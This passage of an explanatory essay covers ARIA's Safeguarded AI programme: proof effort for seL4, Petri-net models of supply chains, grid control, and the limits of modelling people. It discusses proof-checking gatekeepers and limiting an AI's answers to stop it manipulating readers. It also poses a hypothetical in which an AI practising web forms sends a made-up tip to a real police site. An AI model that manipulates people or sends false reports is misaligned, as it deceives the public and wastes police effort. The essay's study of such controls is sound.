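The seL4 proof mainly required labour, about 20 person-years by Klein and colleagues' count. Eleven went into the kernel itself and nine into tools, libraries and methods that other projects could reuse, so they expected a similar kernel to need only about six. But even if effort grew only in proportion to the code, eleven person-years for 8,700 lines would mean more than 1,200 for a program of a million lines. Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

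A shared library could let many projects share some of this work. *CSLib* (2026) describes an attempt to build one for computer science in Lean, as a counterpart to Mathlib. Its developers say that Lean still has only limited formal computer science, and they want the library to support the verification of large real-world programs as well as research. A team that wants to verify a firewall, for example, needs formal definitions of a programming language, a network message and what happens when several processes run at once. If no library has them, the team must write its own, and the next team may write slightly different ones.

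Some of the effort goes into searching for a proof rather than defining things. Two programs that each take 10 steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such programs in about 5.5 trillion. Ammann accepts that finding a conventional proof that covers every possible order may be impractical in a complex system. One alternative is a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The quantity *x* + *u*²/(2*B*) was the certificate for the braking vehicle. Once somebody has thought of it, checking that it never increases takes two lines. Ammann wants AI systems to do the searching.

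For software, the main obstacles are plausibly a lack of shared libraries and the effort that proofs take, at least where people can easily say what the program should do. "Keep these two programs apart" is a clear requirement. Saying formally what a hospital's record system should do is much harder, and making proofs easier won't solve that.

### Supply chains

A supply chain mixes parts that people designed with parts they didn't. The startup HASH leads an ARIA-funded project on medicine supply chains. For *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, HASH's researchers interviewed more than 80 professionals at over 40 companies in 2025, and worked with the University of Oxford to turn the processes the interviewees described into mathematical models.

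HASH models these processes with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between circles whenever an event happens. A September 2026 post in Ink & Switch's notebook on the ARIA programme gives the example of a factory's liquid nitrogen tank, which holds up to 54 units and starts with 42. The production line uses some of the nitrogen, and some boils off. When the level falls to 15, a sensor triggers an order for 12 more units, and at most two loads can be on order at once.

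This net has a finite number of states, so a computer can list every state the net can reach. The tank isn't full in any of them. Even if two loads arrive while the tank still holds 15 units, it reaches only 39.

The same check reveals a fault in a different ordering rule, under which the supplier sends a load each time the factory has used 8 units. Suppose that the tank holds 10 units, the counter of units used has just restarted and no delivery is on its way. The factory uses 5 units and the other 5 boil off. The tank is empty, the counter is stuck at 5, and nothing in the model will ever trigger another order. We can find this fault without measuring how fast nitrogen boils, but the conclusion assumes that nobody at the factory phones the supplier.

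A more realistic version of the model tracks the level and pressure as continuous quantities and includes random delays. It uses a type of Petri net that Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed at a Dutch aerospace laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to study by testing. Continuous quantities give the model infinitely many states, so a computer can't list them, and the proofs described above no longer apply directly. The Ink & Switch post calls extending formal guarantees to these models an open research problem. Provers such as KeYmaera X can already handle some continuous systems, like the braking vehicle, but nobody has a general method for models that combine all these features, so the missing mathematics here is theory that still has to be invented.

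In the meantime, modellers can estimate risks by simulation. Ordinary simulation would need billions of runs to estimate a probability of one in a billion, but some methods steer the runs towards the rare failures and then correct the estimate for this bias. The result is still a probability within the model, and it can depend heavily on seemingly minor choices.

For example, a simpler version of the gas model draws journey times from an exponential distribution with an average of 6 hours. If the factory orders when it has 16 units left and loses 0.96 units an hour, the tank lasts about 16.7 hours. If a tanker leaves at once, it has a 6% chance of arriving too late. HASH's modellers point out that this distribution is unrealistic, because it allows a tanker to arrive almost immediately or to take far longer than average. Their fuller model uses a lognormal distribution. With a median of 6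 hours and two-thirds of journeys taking between 4.4 and 8.1 hours, the chance of a late arrival would be about 0.03%. Only delivery records can show which distribution is closer to the truth.

The notebook's models are demonstrations, and the modellers say what they simplify. The models assume that customers use gas at a constant rate and that the weather doesn't affect boil-off. The supplier's simulated plant breaks down every 90 hours on average, far more often than a real one, so that readers can see the effect in a simulation.

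Access to usable data was the most consistent barrier to pilot projects. Some factory machines store data only locally, and suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share theirs. HASH generated synthetic data to build prototypes, but acknowledges that proper validation still requires companies' own records. Much of what planners know isn't in any system, and they routinely correct their software by hand, for instance when the COVID years distort a forecast.

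Software can also build a Petri net from a company's records, a technique that HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* calls process mining. This helps the model match what usually happens. But if a customs strike has never delayed a shipment, the records won't include one, and somebody will have to think of adding it to the model.

So far the project has produced interviews, models, open-source modelling software and a list of promising uses. HASH planned pilots with multinational firms for 2026 to test whether the most promising ones are feasible and safe. It expects companies to begin with systems that monitor and advise, and to let AI act alone only after experts have checked the model and the company has tested the system in many scenarios.

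Even within one application, different claims run into different obstacles. In a post for Ink & Switch's notebook, HASH's Dei Vilkinsons lists things that an AI system managing a delayed shipment of vaccines must never do. One is to deliver a batch that has failed its quality assessment. The claim that the system never does this is mostly about software and records, and a proof would resemble the proofs about seL4. Another is to choose an intervention that makes the vaccines more likely to get too warm. Proving that the system never does this would require a model of the weather, the routes and the container's insulation, and somebody would have to check each part of the model against measurements.

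### Power grids

ARIA has also funded work on electricity. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, Britain's grid will have to take on millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade. Together they could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants, but there are too many for one computer to direct. The Oxford lab is studying multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn by trial and error to work together. These controllers come without safety guarantees, which the lab says is why the industry hasn't adopted them.

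Grid operators now maintain safety by balancing supply and demand conservatively. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple says this approach is right but costs Britain's National Grid over £3 billion a year. A safety certificate would be valuable if it let operators reduce their safety margin, but a wrong certificate could then do a lot of damage.

The lab lists two main outputs from 2026. One is a method for coordinating large numbers of devices while staying within the network's limits. The other uses reinforcement learning to help steady the grid's frequency by capping the power that data centres' processors draw. Both are ways of controlling devices rather than proofs that the control is safe. The project has a separate goal of connecting the lab's software to a gatekeeper, which would let an AI system act only after checking a proof.

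Both constraints can apply to power grids. The laws of electric circuits are well known and operators measure their networks closely, so parts of a grid model can be very good. Demand for electricity is harder to model because it depends on what millions of people do at home. Ammann also doubts that anyone can find a neat proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable, and hopes to use certificates there too.

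The modeller often doesn't need to know much about any of those people. Suppose a million people own electric cars, and each independently has a 10% chance of charging at six o'clock. The expected number of cars charging is 100,000, and the chance of more than 102,000 is less than one in ten billion. Now suppose an app tells a fifth of the owners that electricity has just become cheap, and those owners all plug in. The number charging rises to about 280,000. The original calculation was correct for owners who act independently, but the app made that assumption false.

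### People and the open internet

In the reply to critics, Ammann says the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the result depends on what particular individuals do and their effects don't average out over a large population. Ammann doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

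Ammann argues that many narrow applications could still add up to something important, especially if they secure critical infrastructure. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating because, he says, advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the method is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing that it is important. He admits that different advocates often make the two arguments.

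Ammann said the approach is meant for AI systems so capable that people might not be able to interact with them safely, partly because the systems might exploit human psychology. Another commenter asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it.

It is hard to find a limit on human actions that is both true and useful. Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestion of allowing a range of human actions works when physics keeps the range small. The robot that Mitsch and colleagues studied was safe around any obstacle moving below a certain speed, so a person's reasons for walking one way or another didn't matter. No similar limit applies to how people respond to a message. They might ignore it or empty their bank account. A model that allows every response is sound, but almost no message can be proved safe under it.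 A narrower model needs a theory of persuasion with reliable error bounds, and psychologists have no such theory to formalise.

Ammann's defence against manipulation is to restrict what the AI system can communicate. The system must prove that its answer is the only correct one. Its remaining choice is whether to give that answer or decline, which conveys one bit of information, so it cannot pick words to influence the reader.

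Designers can limit the number of acceptable answers. If a system can choose any of 1,023 acceptable delivery schedules or decline, its choice carries 10 bits of information. A chatbot can choose from far more answers. If 50 words in a reply each have one acceptable synonym, the reply has about a million billion possible versions.

This removes psychology from the world model, but only for tasks where someone can formally define a correct answer. The commenter wanted to know how much economically valuable work those tasks would cover.

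The programme has a more modest aim for some models that involve people. Ammann hopes that formal methods can make models of epidemics and whole economies easier to combine and audit. Scientists in these fields often aren't sure what causes what, so Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. A proof could then show that two parts of an epidemic model don't contradict each other, but it couldn't show that people will stay at home when the government asks them to.

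To get an idea of what a world model for the open internet would have to contain, suppose someone asks an AI system to practise filling in web forms, and the system sends a made-up tip about an unsolved crime to a real police website.

Sending the police a false tip online involves much the same computer operations as sending a true one, since in both cases somebody fills in a form and the server accepts it. To rule out the false tip, the world model would need to represent what the website is for, who may use it, what the police do with tips and whether this one is true. In an unsolved case, perhaps nobody knows whether it is true. A larger library of formal mathematics would supply none of this information. Nobody could validate such a model in advance for every website either, because people keep creating new ones and changing what the old ones do.

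A cruder model could treat any message to an outsider as possibly harmful, and then the only provably safe choice is to send nothing. Developers could enforce this by running the system in a closed test environment with no internet access. The safety claim would then be about software, that nothing leaves the test environment. Proofs like those for seL4 could support that claim if they covered every way out, but they would not help with an AI system whose job is to use the internet.

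### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's programme has moved towards software. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

Ammann attributes the change to two developments: AI progressed unexpectedly fast, which led ARIA to move the £18 million into tooling, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers came to look less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Dalrymple told ARIA that even before the cancellation, he thought the competition for the £18 million would probably end without a winner.

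The programme also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, though existing projects continue. According to Ammann's programme page, these applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat. That plan depended on the possibility that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but it had. The page describes cybersecurity as the most urgent need.

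Dalrymple added that feedback loops are much faster in information technology, which matters if AI is going to change society soon. His leading idea was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that used to travel along dedicated wires, and AI is enabling more people to attack them. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive, so ARIA also has experience to draw on.

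ARIA doesn't give the difficulty of checking models as a reason for this shift, though anyone who thinks validation is the main obstacle could see it as a retreat to the area where models fit best. ARIA's stated reasons would apply even if everyone had a perfect model of the power grid. The remark about feedback loops comes closest to a concern about validation, but Dalrymple's point was about having an impact sooner. Under Ammann's current call, the security teams that ARIA funds work in eight-week cycles and a separate team attacks what they build, whereas it might take years for a disruption to test a supply-chain model.

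The library side can point out that the money went to tools, including the theory for modelling more kinds of system. Ammann expects to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, which makes sense if tools are what is missing. But "tooling" also covers databases for AI agents, runtime monitors and ways for people to audit specifications. Since the £18 million came from machine learning, ARIA also didn't have to choose between formal mathematics and measurement, so the change is weak evidence for either view. Ammann lists the speed of expansion beyond cybersecurity as an open question, and hasn't decided whether to hold another funding round for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.
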